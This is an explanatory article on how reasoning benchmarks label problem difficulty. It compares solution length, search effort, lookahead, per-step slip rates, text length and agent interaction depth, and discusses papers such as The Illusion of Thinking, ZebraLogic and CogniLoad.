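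To find the effective size, Johnson and colleagues cut operations from the start of the program, ran the rest on the whole picture and kept the shortest version that still gave the right answer. In one picture there are two cubes, both brown, so "What color is the cube?" is enough without mentioning the cylinder, and the program shrinks from seven operations to four. Their generator already rejected questions with an obviously unnecessary part, such as the original question in a picture with a single cube, but it let through cases where the extra cube was the same color.

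This method shortens the original program but doesn't search for a different one, so a question may need even less work than its effective size suggests. Even so, on questions about an object's properties, the accuracy of the tested systems fell as effective size increased, but showed no clear relation to the total number of operations in the question.

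## Why a larger instance is not always harder

Even a correct count of the required steps doesn't tell a builder how hard those steps are to find, or how easily a model will slip while carrying them out. Many benchmarks don't count steps at all and use size as the difficulty label, so a problem with more disks, clauses or people counts as harder. Size mixes up four quantities:

- the length of the text, measured in tokens
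- the number of steps in the shortest solution
- the amount of search it takes to find a solution, measured for example by how often a solver has to back up and try something else
- the chance of at least one slip, which depends on the error rate per step as well as the number of steps

Looking up one name in an alphabetical list of a million people involves a lot of text but hardly any search. Copying out a thousand digits takes a thousand easy steps, but a single mistake makes the copy wrong. A chess problem can fit on one line and have a three-move solution, yet still take an hour to solve.

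### When more conditions mean less search

In 1991, Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that the hard instances of several classic problems cluster around a boundary between mostly solvable and mostly unsolvable ones. A year later, David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque counted the steps that a standard solver took on random 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a random formula with three literals per clause is satisfiable. The solver took few steps when there were few clauses per variable, the most when about half of the formulas were satisfiable, and fewer again as that ratio rose further. For large formulas, the boundary is near 4.26 clauses per variable.

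A formula with 100 variables and 200 clauses has so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. With 1,000 clauses, almost any guess leads to a contradiction within a few steps, so the solver can quickly rule out large groups of possibilities. With 426 clauses, there are few solutions or none, and a wrong guess may not cause a contradiction until much later. The 1,000-clause formula is more than twice as long as the 426-clause one, but a solver usually finishes it sooner.

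To make difficulty track size, a benchmark builder can fix the ratio of clauses to variables and increase the number of variables, which makes the solver's work grow steeply. A builder who varies the ratio also has to balance satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas at each value, because the share that are satisfiable changes with it.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of difficulty for logic-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has *N* houses and *M* attributes, such as the owner's name and favorite drink, and each value belongs to exactly one house. One measure is the number of ways to fill in the grid before reading the clues, (*N*!)^*M*. A puzzle with two houses and six attributes has 64 possible grids, while one with six houses and two attributes has 518,400. Both have 12 cells, so the number of cells is a poor label for difficulty.

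The second measure is the number of conflicts in Z3, a widely used solver. A conflict occurs when the solver's choices so far contradict each other and it has to back up. Lin and colleagues ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the conflict counts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by straightforward deduction alone.

Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million possible grids or more than 20 conflicts. In the group with the fewest possible grids, o1 solved 97.2% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 80.0%. In the group with the most, they solved 42.5% and 0.5%, respectively. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning for each conflict, but the amount levelled off above 30 conflicts.

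These results don't show which measure is better, because both tend to grow with the grid. A fairer test would check whether, among puzzles of the same grid size, those with more conflicts are harder. The number of conflicts also depends on the solver and on how the builder translates the clues into logic, so counts from different solvers aren't comparable. But conflicts can reflect the effect of extra clues, which grid size can't. The generator removes clues for as long as the remaining ones still determine the answer. Putting a few back would lengthen the text and leave the grid unchanged, but would usually reduce the search. Neither measure shows how many clues a particular answer needs, and most cells in these puzzles have no mandatory step.

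### Lookahead

In path-finding problems, lookahead measures search more directly. Suppose one-way links join the nodes of a graph, and a model has to get from a start node to a goal. A breadth-first search looks at every node one link from the start, then every node two links away, and so on. Lookahead is the number of these rounds needed to be certain of the correct first move. The search can stop when it reaches the goal or when only one exit from the start could still lead there.

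A graph with 10,000 nodes has a lookahead of 1 if the start links directly to the goal. A chain of 1,000 nodes also has a lookahead of 1, because there is only one way to go. But a graph with 101 nodes has a lookahead of 50 if two corridors of 50 nodes lead away from the start and the goal is at the far end of one of them. If the other corridor ended after three nodes, the search could stop after a few steps.

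Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, used this measure to re-examine NLGraph, a benchmark with problems about paths in graphs. Its hard graphs have at least 26 nodes, but each possible link exists with a probability of at least 0.3, so nearly all the nodes are close to each other. They calculated an average lookahead of at most about 1.8. On these problems, o3-mini gave a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but these scores provide little evidence of how well the models search.

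Their own dataset, DeepRD, has lookaheads from 2 to 800 and graphs with 2, 4, 8 or 16 exits from the start. When the reasoning models had to write out the whole path, their accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more exits. The researchers also turned the graphs into rules such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of a proof. In that version, accuracy collapsed at a lookahead of around 16 to 32. It levelled off near 50% with two exits and 25% with four, the accuracy expected from guessing.

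In DeepRD, the list of links grows along with the lookahead. A lookahead of 800 requires at least two long corridors, so the problem must list about 1,600 links or more. Chains help separate the two effects, because even a long chain needs no search. The models did better on chains than on graphs with two exits, but their accuracy still dropped quickly as the chains got longer. When the links were listed in the order of travel, accuracy was almost perfect. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the next link in a long, jumbled list.

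R1's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 cases with a lookahead of at least 300 in which R1 had wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them it had missed a link partway along the path, and in five it had missed one of the links from the start. After the mistake, it usually followed the wrong branch correctly. The researchers conclude that these models don't generalize to more complex reasoning. But a model that can search correctly and eventually misreads the list could produce the same results.

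A benchmark builder could isolate the effect of search by keeping the number of links fixed and changing only where the dead ends are. In the two-corridor graph, moving links from the wrong corridor to a part that can't be reached from the start would lower the lookahead without shortening the text.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about solution length began when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used four puzzles. Two of them caused most of the argument:

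- In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to about zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving abilities and that their reasoning has a fundamental scaling limit.

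The number of moves didn't predict which puzzle a model would fail. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and could make about 100 correct moves with ten disks. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and went wrong around the fourth move.

A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi without search. Every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. River Crossing with three pairs has no rule this simple, and every crossing has to satisfy the condition in the boat and on both banks. But the need for search can't fully explain the difficulty, because six people and a boat can be placed on two banks in only 128 ways. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions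 in training.

Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. The experiment used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but six or more pairs can't cross with that boat. The grader marked every answer to these unsolvable puzzles wrong, so a model that correctly called one impossible would have got no credit. Lawsen doesn't report how often models did so.

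In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists. That is a good defense of their main result, but running a solver on each puzzle first would have identified the impossible ones.

River Crossing with a four-person boat is a good example of a larger problem being easier. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings but no search. Later in 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the Apple study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models easily handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when asked for the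 solution in stages.

Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens on the Tower of Hanoi. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks take 82,000, while the limit for most models was 64,000. This would explain failures with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from the revised paper. Lawsen acknowledges that it can't explain why most models failed before nine disks. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites a replication in which one wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

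Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models usually made a wrong move long before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, so these early mistakes are strong evidence against output length as the main cause.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to measure their accuracy precisely. The models could produce a correct method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

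Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, but it didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. They took this to mean that the models struggle even to follow given steps. That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to do all the searching.

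The wording of the question can also change how much search a puzzle requires. Lawsen noted that the original prompt for the block-stacking puzzle asked for the shortest solution, while the grader accepted any valid one. Finding a fairly short solution is easy, but finding the shortest is hard in general. The prompt in the revised paper no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### How small slips add up

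Occasional slips can explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, its chance of completing *n* moves is *p*^*n*. At 99.9% per move, it will complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks about 36% of the time. Small differences in accuracy per move have very large effects:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
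|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time at the next five. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's reliability on each move has not changed.

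We can check this against R1, which solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. If its error rate per move is constant, it makes about 99.3% of moves correctly and should solve the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time. In 25 attempts, we would expect one success or none, which matches the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported at nine disks.

Slips also explain why the first mistake comes so early, since at 99% accuracy per move it comes around move 100 on average, however many moves remain. Slips can occur without randomness in the choice of words, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same puzzle can still get a disk's position wrong. Shojaee and colleagues argue against random slips because R1 still collapsed when they removed that randomness, but their test rules out only one source of error.

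With 12 disks, Claude made its first mistake before move 50, but with 10 disks it got past move 100 without one. This doesn't fit a constant error rate, and the rate may have been higher on the larger puzzle.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of slips in a task that needs no search. The models received a list of words with a number for each, then had to give a running total as words were named one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the small open models tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

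Sinha and colleagues also give a formula for how many steps a model can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, compared with about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy. A benchmark of short problems would barely distinguish these two models, but on 300-step problems the first would succeed about 5% of the time and the second about 74%.

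The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. In the experiment, though, the error rate was higher in later turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as they put more mistakes into this history, so the models apparently became less accurate after seeing their own errors. Some models also did worse late in the task even when the history had no mistakes, which suggests that the length of the text matters too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by the earlier mistakes.

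Finally, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may handle much longer lists.

A benchmark builder can measure slips separately by starting the model partway through a solution and asking for the next ten moves. If the model gets these right from most positions but fails the whole puzzle, the benchmark mainly measures reliability over a long run of moves. That can be worth measuring, but the builder should state it in the difficulty label.

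### Longer text

A longer problem usually contains more to do as well as more to read. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025), in *CogniLoad*, tried to separate the two. Each of their puzzles describes what a few people are wearing, eating or listening to, then gives a series of changes, such as "the people wearing green socks listen to electronic music". The question asks about one person at the end. The generator has three settings:

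- Length is the number of changes, from 20 to 250.
- Intrinsic difficulty, from 1 to 10, controls the number of people and attributes and how complicated each change can be.
- The relevant share, from 5% to 95%, is the percentage of changes that affect the person in the question. The rest are distractors.

Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models and found that length was the main constraint. On puzzles with 250 changes, only GPT-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) got more than half right. o3's accuracy fell 31 points from the shortest puzzles to the longest, and 16 points from the lowest intrinsic difficulty to the highest. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, whose accuracy fell 24 and 18 points. These comparisons depend on the range the researchers chose for each setting.

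Some of the drop came from a limit of 32,000 tokens on the problem and answer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit on 268 of its 350 longest puzzles, so its results at that length show very little about whether it could follow the changes. GPT-5 reached it on 32 of 350, which accounts for more than a third of its errors at that length.

The settings are also not fully independent. If half of the changes are relevant, a puzzle with 20 changes has 10 relevant ones and a puzzle with 250 has 125, so a longer puzzle also takes more steps to solve. Raising the intrinsic difficulty also makes the text longer, because there are more people to describe and each change has more parts.

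A comparison within the benchmark could better isolate the effect of text length. A puzzle with 50 changes, half of them relevant, has 25 changes to apply, as does a puzzle with 250 changes, 10% of them relevant. But the second has five times as many changes to read. Even some relevant changes may not affect the answer, since later ones can overwrite earlier ones, as in the Boxes stories.

Many models did worst when about 25% to 50% of the changes were relevant, and better at both extremes. With the length fixed, raising this share removes distractors but adds changes to keep track of, so it can make a puzzle harder or easier. At the lowest share, a model can also take the shortcut of ignoring every change and answering with the starting value. Only one change in a 20-change puzzle then affects the person in the question. At an intrinsic difficulty of 3, that change leaves the answer at its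 starting value about half the time, so the shortcut would get about 50% of these puzzles right.

In a later conference poster, Kaiser and colleagues report that raising both length and intrinsic difficulty hurt 17 of the 22 models more than the two separate losses would predict. For these models, varying one setting at a time would underestimate how hard the long, complicated puzzles are. They found no such effect for GPT-5 or o3.

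### Counting operations and lines of code

Some benchmarks label problems by the amount of calculation in a known solution. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates arithmetic word problems from a graph that shows how each quantity depends on others. The label is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. On the hardest set of problems, GPT-4o's accuracy first fell below 50% at 18 operations, o3-mini's at 70 and DeepSeek-R1's at 100.

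The operation count is a useful measure of difficulty within one type of problem, but two problems with the same count can differ in difficulty. A forward problem might give the numbers of lions and monkeys in a zoo and ask for the total. A reverse problem gives the total and the number of lions and asks for the number of monkeys. Each takes one operation, but in the reverse problem the reader has to work out what to subtract. In the medium set, 17 of the 18 models did worse on reverse problems than on forward ones with the same counts. The difference was less consistent in the hardest set, where five models did better on the reverse problems.

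The operation count also treats 5 + 3 and 48 × 17 as equal, and a solver may find a shorter route than the one in the graph. Zhou and colleagues found that some models wrote such long explanations in the easiest set that they reached the output limit, which was 4,000 tokens for many of them, and accuracy suddenly dropped. The researchers therefore made the question harder by asking for every variable with a given value instead of the value of one variable.

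Accuracy generally stayed high at first and then fell steeply, which a constant error rate per operation wouldn't produce. For o3-mini, it dropped below 50% at 70 operations and below 10% at 110. If the error rate had stayed the same, accuracy at 110 would still have been about 34%. The rate therefore seems to rise in longer problems, as it did in the running totals.

LongReasonArena labels a problem's difficulty by the number of lines of code that a reference program executes while solving it. Ding and colleagues found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell almost linearly with the logarithm of this number, and they took this as support for the label. But the inputs also get longer, from a median of 64 tokens at Level 1 to 1,983 at Level 3, so text length could explain part of the decline.

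The selection of problems also favors the label. Ding and colleagues discarded an exercise if QwQ solved all five of its Level 3 samples. This removes problems that take many lines but are easy for a model, which are the cases that would count against the label.

The number of executed lines depends on which program the builder runs. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in a list of 1,000 that add up to a target. A program that tries every pair may check nearly 500,000 of them, which would put the problem in Level 3. A program that stores the numbers it has already checked needs only about 1,000 checks, which would put the same problem in Level 1. Lines also differ in how much work they do, since one may compare two numbers while another sorts the whole list.

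Ding and colleagues studied this two-number task separately and found that models almost always failed when the list had 1,000 numbers. The models skipped numbers, gave them the wrong positions or failed to notice that the number they needed was in the list. Arithmetic was rarely the cause, since 98% of the equations in the models' reasoning were correct. Looking something up can therefore be the hard part for a language model, even in a line of code that a computer executes instantly. The number of lookups in lists of a given length might be a better difficulty label for this task.

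### Choosing a measure

No single number works for every task. The table gives a suitable main measure for several common types, along with something the builder should hold fixed or report separately:

| Type of task | Main measure | Hold fixed or report separately |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability problems | Solver conflicts, averaged over several runs | Clauses per variable, and the balance of answers at each size |
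| Logic-grid puzzles | Solver conflicts, averaged over several runs | Grid size and number of clues |
| Finding a path or the next step of a proof | Lookahead | Number of exits from the start, and total number of links or rules |
| Carrying out a known procedure, such as the Tower of Hanoi | Number of steps | Accuracy per step from positions partway through, and the output limit |
| Planning under constraints, such as River Crossing | Length of the shortest plan and the number of states a solver explores | Whether a plan exists, and whether the model must find the shortest one |
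| Tracking changes in a story | Number of changes the answer depends on | Text length and number of distractors |
| Arithmetic word problems | Fewest operations that give the answer | Forward or reverse form, and size of the numbers |
| Simulating a program | Number of basic operations under a stated method | Input length, and number of lookups |
| Agent tasks with tools | Interaction depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence | Number of actions that could happen at the same time |

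## Testing difficulty labels against how models perform

Whatever difficulty label a builder chooses, they still have to check that models do worse as it rises. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak et al., 2025) ranked the problems in six datasets by how well thousands of models had done on them. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, problems with more solution steps tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of 0.49. In MATH, the number of steps had almost no relationship with difficulty, with a correlation of −0.08.

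Labels based on the number of reasoning steps can also fail within a single benchmark. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, which annotators labelled easy, medium or hard by step count. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of 12 models. The paper attributes this to the labels, which seems right, but only 64 questions are labelled hard, so chance may have changed the order of the levels for some models.

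### Why a falling score is not enough

Accuracy can fall as the difficulty label rises for reasons other than intrinsic difficulty. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), average accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 91.2% on problems with one or two steps to 66.7% on those with seven or more. The paper attributes the drop to intrinsic difficulty because all three models showed the same pattern. That agreement only rules out a quirk of one model, because all three read the same problems and anything else that changes with the number of steps would affect all of them.

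Text length and the balance of answers often change with the difficulty label, and longer problems may contain more of some phrase that models misread. Output limits can also affect results. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the average reply grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens on the easiest puzzles to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. A limit of 32,000 tokens would have cut off many answers to the hard puzzles and few to the easy ones.

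### How to run the test

A builder with a working generator can deal with most of this by design:

1. Generate problems that differ in one quantity and match in everything else, as PetriBench's separate settings for relevant structure and distractors allow.
2. Run several models of different strengths, with room to finish their answers, and count unfinished answers separately.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the label and each problem's pass rate, then repeat the calculation with controls for whatever still varies.
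4. Shuffle the labels at random many times and recalculate. If shuffled labels often give a correlation as strong as the real one, the result could be luck. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses this check.
5. Leave out comparisons in which a model is already guessing or already perfect.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues) varies depth, the number of required steps, from 5 to 50 while fixing the other settings that define a problem's content. With 40 trials at each depth, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Two depths could easily differ by 15 points by chance, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single drop.

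The controls in step 3 matter when the builder can't fully separate two quantities. A partial correlation estimates how strongly the label *L* and the pass rate *A* are related once we remove what a third quantity *X*, such as text length, explains in both:

*r*(*L*, *A* given *X*) = (*r*(*L*, *A*) − *r*(*L*, *X*) × *r*(*A*, *X*)) / √((1 − *r*(*L*, *X*)²)(1 − *r*(*A*, *X*)²))

Suppose the label has a rank correlation of −0.50 with the pass rate, and text length has a correlation of −0.60 with the pass rate and 0.80 with the label. The partial correlation between the label and the pass rate, controlling for text length, is then (−0.50 + 0.48) / 0.48, or about −0.04. The label adds almost nothing to what text length already predicts, even though it looks good on its own. This method can only control for measured quantities.

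PetriBench illustrates step 5. When Koussios and colleagues wrote the same nets in three text formats, accuracy still fell from easy to medium to hard, except where models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the hard level, 17 of the 36 configurations scored below 27.5%. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 28.3% on easy, 23.7% on medium and 23.5% on hard. The medium and hard scores are both close to chance, so they are no evidence about whether the hard problems are harder than the medium ones.

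The same issue can hide the effect of changing a problem, because a model that never solves the original can't do worse on the changed version. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tests how misleading details affect models on an economics exam, therefore reports how often a model failed every attempt at the original version of a task. It also repeats the analysis without the tasks that a model rarely solved.

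### What made FLD×2 hard for two models

FLD×2 is a useful test case because its stated depths differ so much from the number of mandatory steps, which are the steps that every proof contains. Juran and colleagues gave 763 of its problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, both at low reasoning effort. The correct answer was always "follows" or "contradicted". When the models were wrong, they nearly always answered "undetermined", so they had usually failed to find a proof rather than found a wrong one.

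Errors increased with the stated length of the proof, but longer proofs also relied more often on a universal statement, meaning one about everything of a certain kind. GPT-OSS-120B got 44% of problems right when the dataset's own proof used a universal statement and 77% when it didn't. DeepSeek got 77% and 96%, excluding 59 replies that gave no answer. Even among problems of the same stated length, GPT-OSS-120B scored 20 to 40 points lower when the proof used a universal statement. Stated length still helped predict errors after the researchers accounted for universal statements, but as a difficulty label it missed a large part of what made the problems hard.

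Some of the models' errors came from the English wording of the problems. FLD×2 usually expresses universal statements with "some" or "something", so "Something that is red is heavy" is supposed to mean that every red thing is heavy. In their replies, the models often treated such sentences as being about one particular thing, as most people would. The researchers took 161 problems with these statements, changed only the quantifier (from "something" to "everything", for example) and ran each model three times on each version. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek.

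Both gains are borderline, with 95% intervals of 0 to 13 points and −1 to 11 points. The gains are also much smaller than the gaps between problems with and without universal statements, so wording is probably only one cause of those gaps. The researchers compared only replies from the same day, because an earlier run of the same prompts had given results that differed by as much as the effect. Anyone testing a small change in wording should also compare only same-day replies.

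Having several routes to the answer didn't make problems easier either. GPT-OSS-120B did better when every step of the smallest proof was required, and worse when the same premises could be combined in different ways. The researchers found no such effect for DeepSeek. More routes can only help a solver that considers all of them, but a model may lose track of where it is in the proof.

### When every step is mandatory

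Juran and colleagues then ran the test on problems from their own generator, in which every planned step is mandatory and universal statements always begin with words like "every" or "all". These are the accuracies on problems whose answer was "follows" or "contradicted":

| Mandatory steps | Problems | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (low effort) | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-OSS-120B (low effort) | GPT-OSS-120B (high effort) |
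|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| 4–7 | 73 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 45% |
| 8–12 | 139 | 100% | 99% | 13% | 22% |
| 13 or more | 166 | 100% | 95% | 10% | 13% |

The label predicts GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy very well. The model's accuracy is far below what guessing would give because it answers "undetermined" when it can't find a proof, which is always wrong on these problems. Text length doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy still fell from 58% with up to seven steps to 17% with 13 or more. But at high effort, the number of premises predicted errors about as strongly as the number of steps did. In every mistake the researchers traced by hand, the model had reported a premise as missing when it was in the text, so some of the difficulty may come from finding the right sentence.

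DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of the same problems, from two steps to twenty. Its perfect score is evidence that the problems are solvable as written, but testing only DeepSeek would not have shown which problems are harder. A benchmark can truthfully label a problem "13 mandatory steps", but a "hard" label should say which model the problem is hard for.

### Work and interaction depth in terminal tasks

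Agent benchmarks need a different count, because an agent can act and look at the result. In a terminal task, the agent controls a computer through typed commands. On each turn it sends one or more, reads the output and decides what to do next. Builders often describe such a task as long because models take many turns to finish it, but some models take more turns because they check their work more often.

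In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of task length. Work is the number of command lines the task needs if the agent already knows everything about the computer. Interaction depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent can't choose its next commands until it has read the output of the previous ones.

An agent can script responses to outcomes it foresees, so only surprises and outputs it has to read for itself add depth. Creating 200 user accounts from a list is a lot of work, but one script can do it in a single turn. Starting an old database might take only five commands, but the agent needs about five turns if each attempt ends in an unfamiliar error message.

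The formal definition is

*D*\* = min over strategies π of (max over starting states *e* of *n*(π, *e*))

where *n*(π, *e*) is the number of turns that strategy π needs from state *e*. The possible starting states differ in details that the instructions leave open, such as software versions and default settings. Depth is therefore the number of turns that the best strategy needs in the worst case.

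Nobody can search through every strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by running models with a limited number of turns:

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice without a tight limit. If it fails both times, the task gets no estimate.
2. The model tries again with a cap of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, starting from the lowest. The instructions state the cap, and the run stops when the model reaches it.
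3. The estimate, *D*, is the smallest cap at which at least one of two runs succeeds.
4. GLM-5.3-Flash tries the caps below that estimate, and any success lowers *D*.

For work, they count the lines in the task's reference solution.

The method needs models that combine commands when turns are scarce. To check whether models do this, the researchers made tasks with ten steps that a short script could finish in two or three turns. With a cap of three turns, both chosen models passed all 12 runs, while an older model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, passed none because it kept working through the steps one or two at a time. The researchers also made a control task with six steps, each encrypted with the previous step's answer, so that every step needed its own turn. As intended, no model passed this task in three turns.

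### What the audit found

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six datasets. Programs or language models had generated four of them (TMax, FACET, SETA and RST), and people had written or reviewed the other two (Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld-Verified). These are the results, with medians over the solved tasks:

| Dataset | Solved / sampled | Turns without a tight limit | Estimated depth | Depth of 5 or more | Lines of work |
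|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 94 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 58 |
| FACET | 53 / 210 | 7 | 2 | 8% | 204 |
| SETA | 91 / 100 | 5 | 1 | 2% | 25 |
| RST | 58 / 200 | 7 | 2 | 21% | 119 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37 / 39 | 8 | 1 | 11% | 44 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 68 / 85 | 9 | 1 | 10% | 11 |

Of the 296 solved synthetic tasks, 278 (94%) could be done in three turns or fewer. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the model could send every command without seeing any output. The synthetic tasks involved more work than the human-curated ones, with a median of 68 lines against 17, but were no more likely to need many turns.

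A task with a depth of 1 can still be a fair test of planning, but it doesn't test whether an agent can stay on track through a long interaction. When models solved such tasks in one turn, they issued about as many commands as before but wrote nearly twice as much text, apparently because they had to reason about things they would otherwise have looked up.

The researchers also generated 105 tasks by having an agent carry out each part on a real system before writing the next. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54, and 44 of those had an estimated depth of at least 40. The tasks arrive in up to six parts, which adds a few turns, so the researchers merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions. They report that depth didn't decrease for 17. But in nine of those 17, the model no longer solved the task within the original number of turns, which weakens the comparison.

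### Which measure predicts failure

Deeper tasks have lower pass rates, but the correlation is modest. Huang and colleagues compared depth with published results of other models on the 105 solved human-curated tasks. After they controlled for work, the rank correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31, or −0.49 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone. On their own tasks it was −0.29, with a 95% interval from −0.53 to −0.02. A correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in ranks that work leaves unexplained. The number of turns a model took had no clear relation to the pass rate once they controlled for depth (+0.06).

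Tasks with both high depth and a lot of work had clearly lower pass rates than the rest, but tasks with only one did not. A builder should therefore report both rather than combine them into one label.

Difficulty labels set during generation did much worse. Their correlations with pass rates were between −0.07 and −0.11, and most of the drop in pass rates came at the hardest level, which had few tasks. These labels record how hard a task the generator was asked to write, which makes the weak correlations less surprising. Asking models to rate finished tasks may not help much either. In *Wrong and More Confident*, models could identify the very hardest exam tasks, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to their own success.

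Difficulty labels matched model performance better in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the one dataset whose creators state that people wrote the labels. The task authors' ratings had a correlation of −0.46 with pass rates. In a sample of tasks, 9 of the 11 rated hard needed at least two turns, compared with 8 of the 28 rated easy or medium. Part of this advantage may come from more reliable pass rates, since the Terminal-Bench figures average 15 leaderboard entries, while those for the synthetic datasets come from one or two models.

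Human judgment isn't always a good guide to how hard a problem is for a model. Kordi and colleagues found little or no relation between most human measures, such as school grade, and difficulty for models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that human and model difficulty diverged as GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning. Good human ratings are useful, but they need to be tested against model performance like any other label.

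### How far to trust the depth estimate

The estimate depends on which models are run. Huang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash on 160 existing tasks, and adding its results lowered the estimate for 40 of them. Before this addition, 40 tasks had estimates of at least five turns, and 11 of those fell below five. A third model would probably lower a few more estimates. The order of the tasks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the old and new estimates, so *D* is better for comparing tasks than as an exact number of turns. It can also be too low, because a model that correctly guesses a software version saves a turn it would have needed had it guessed wrong.

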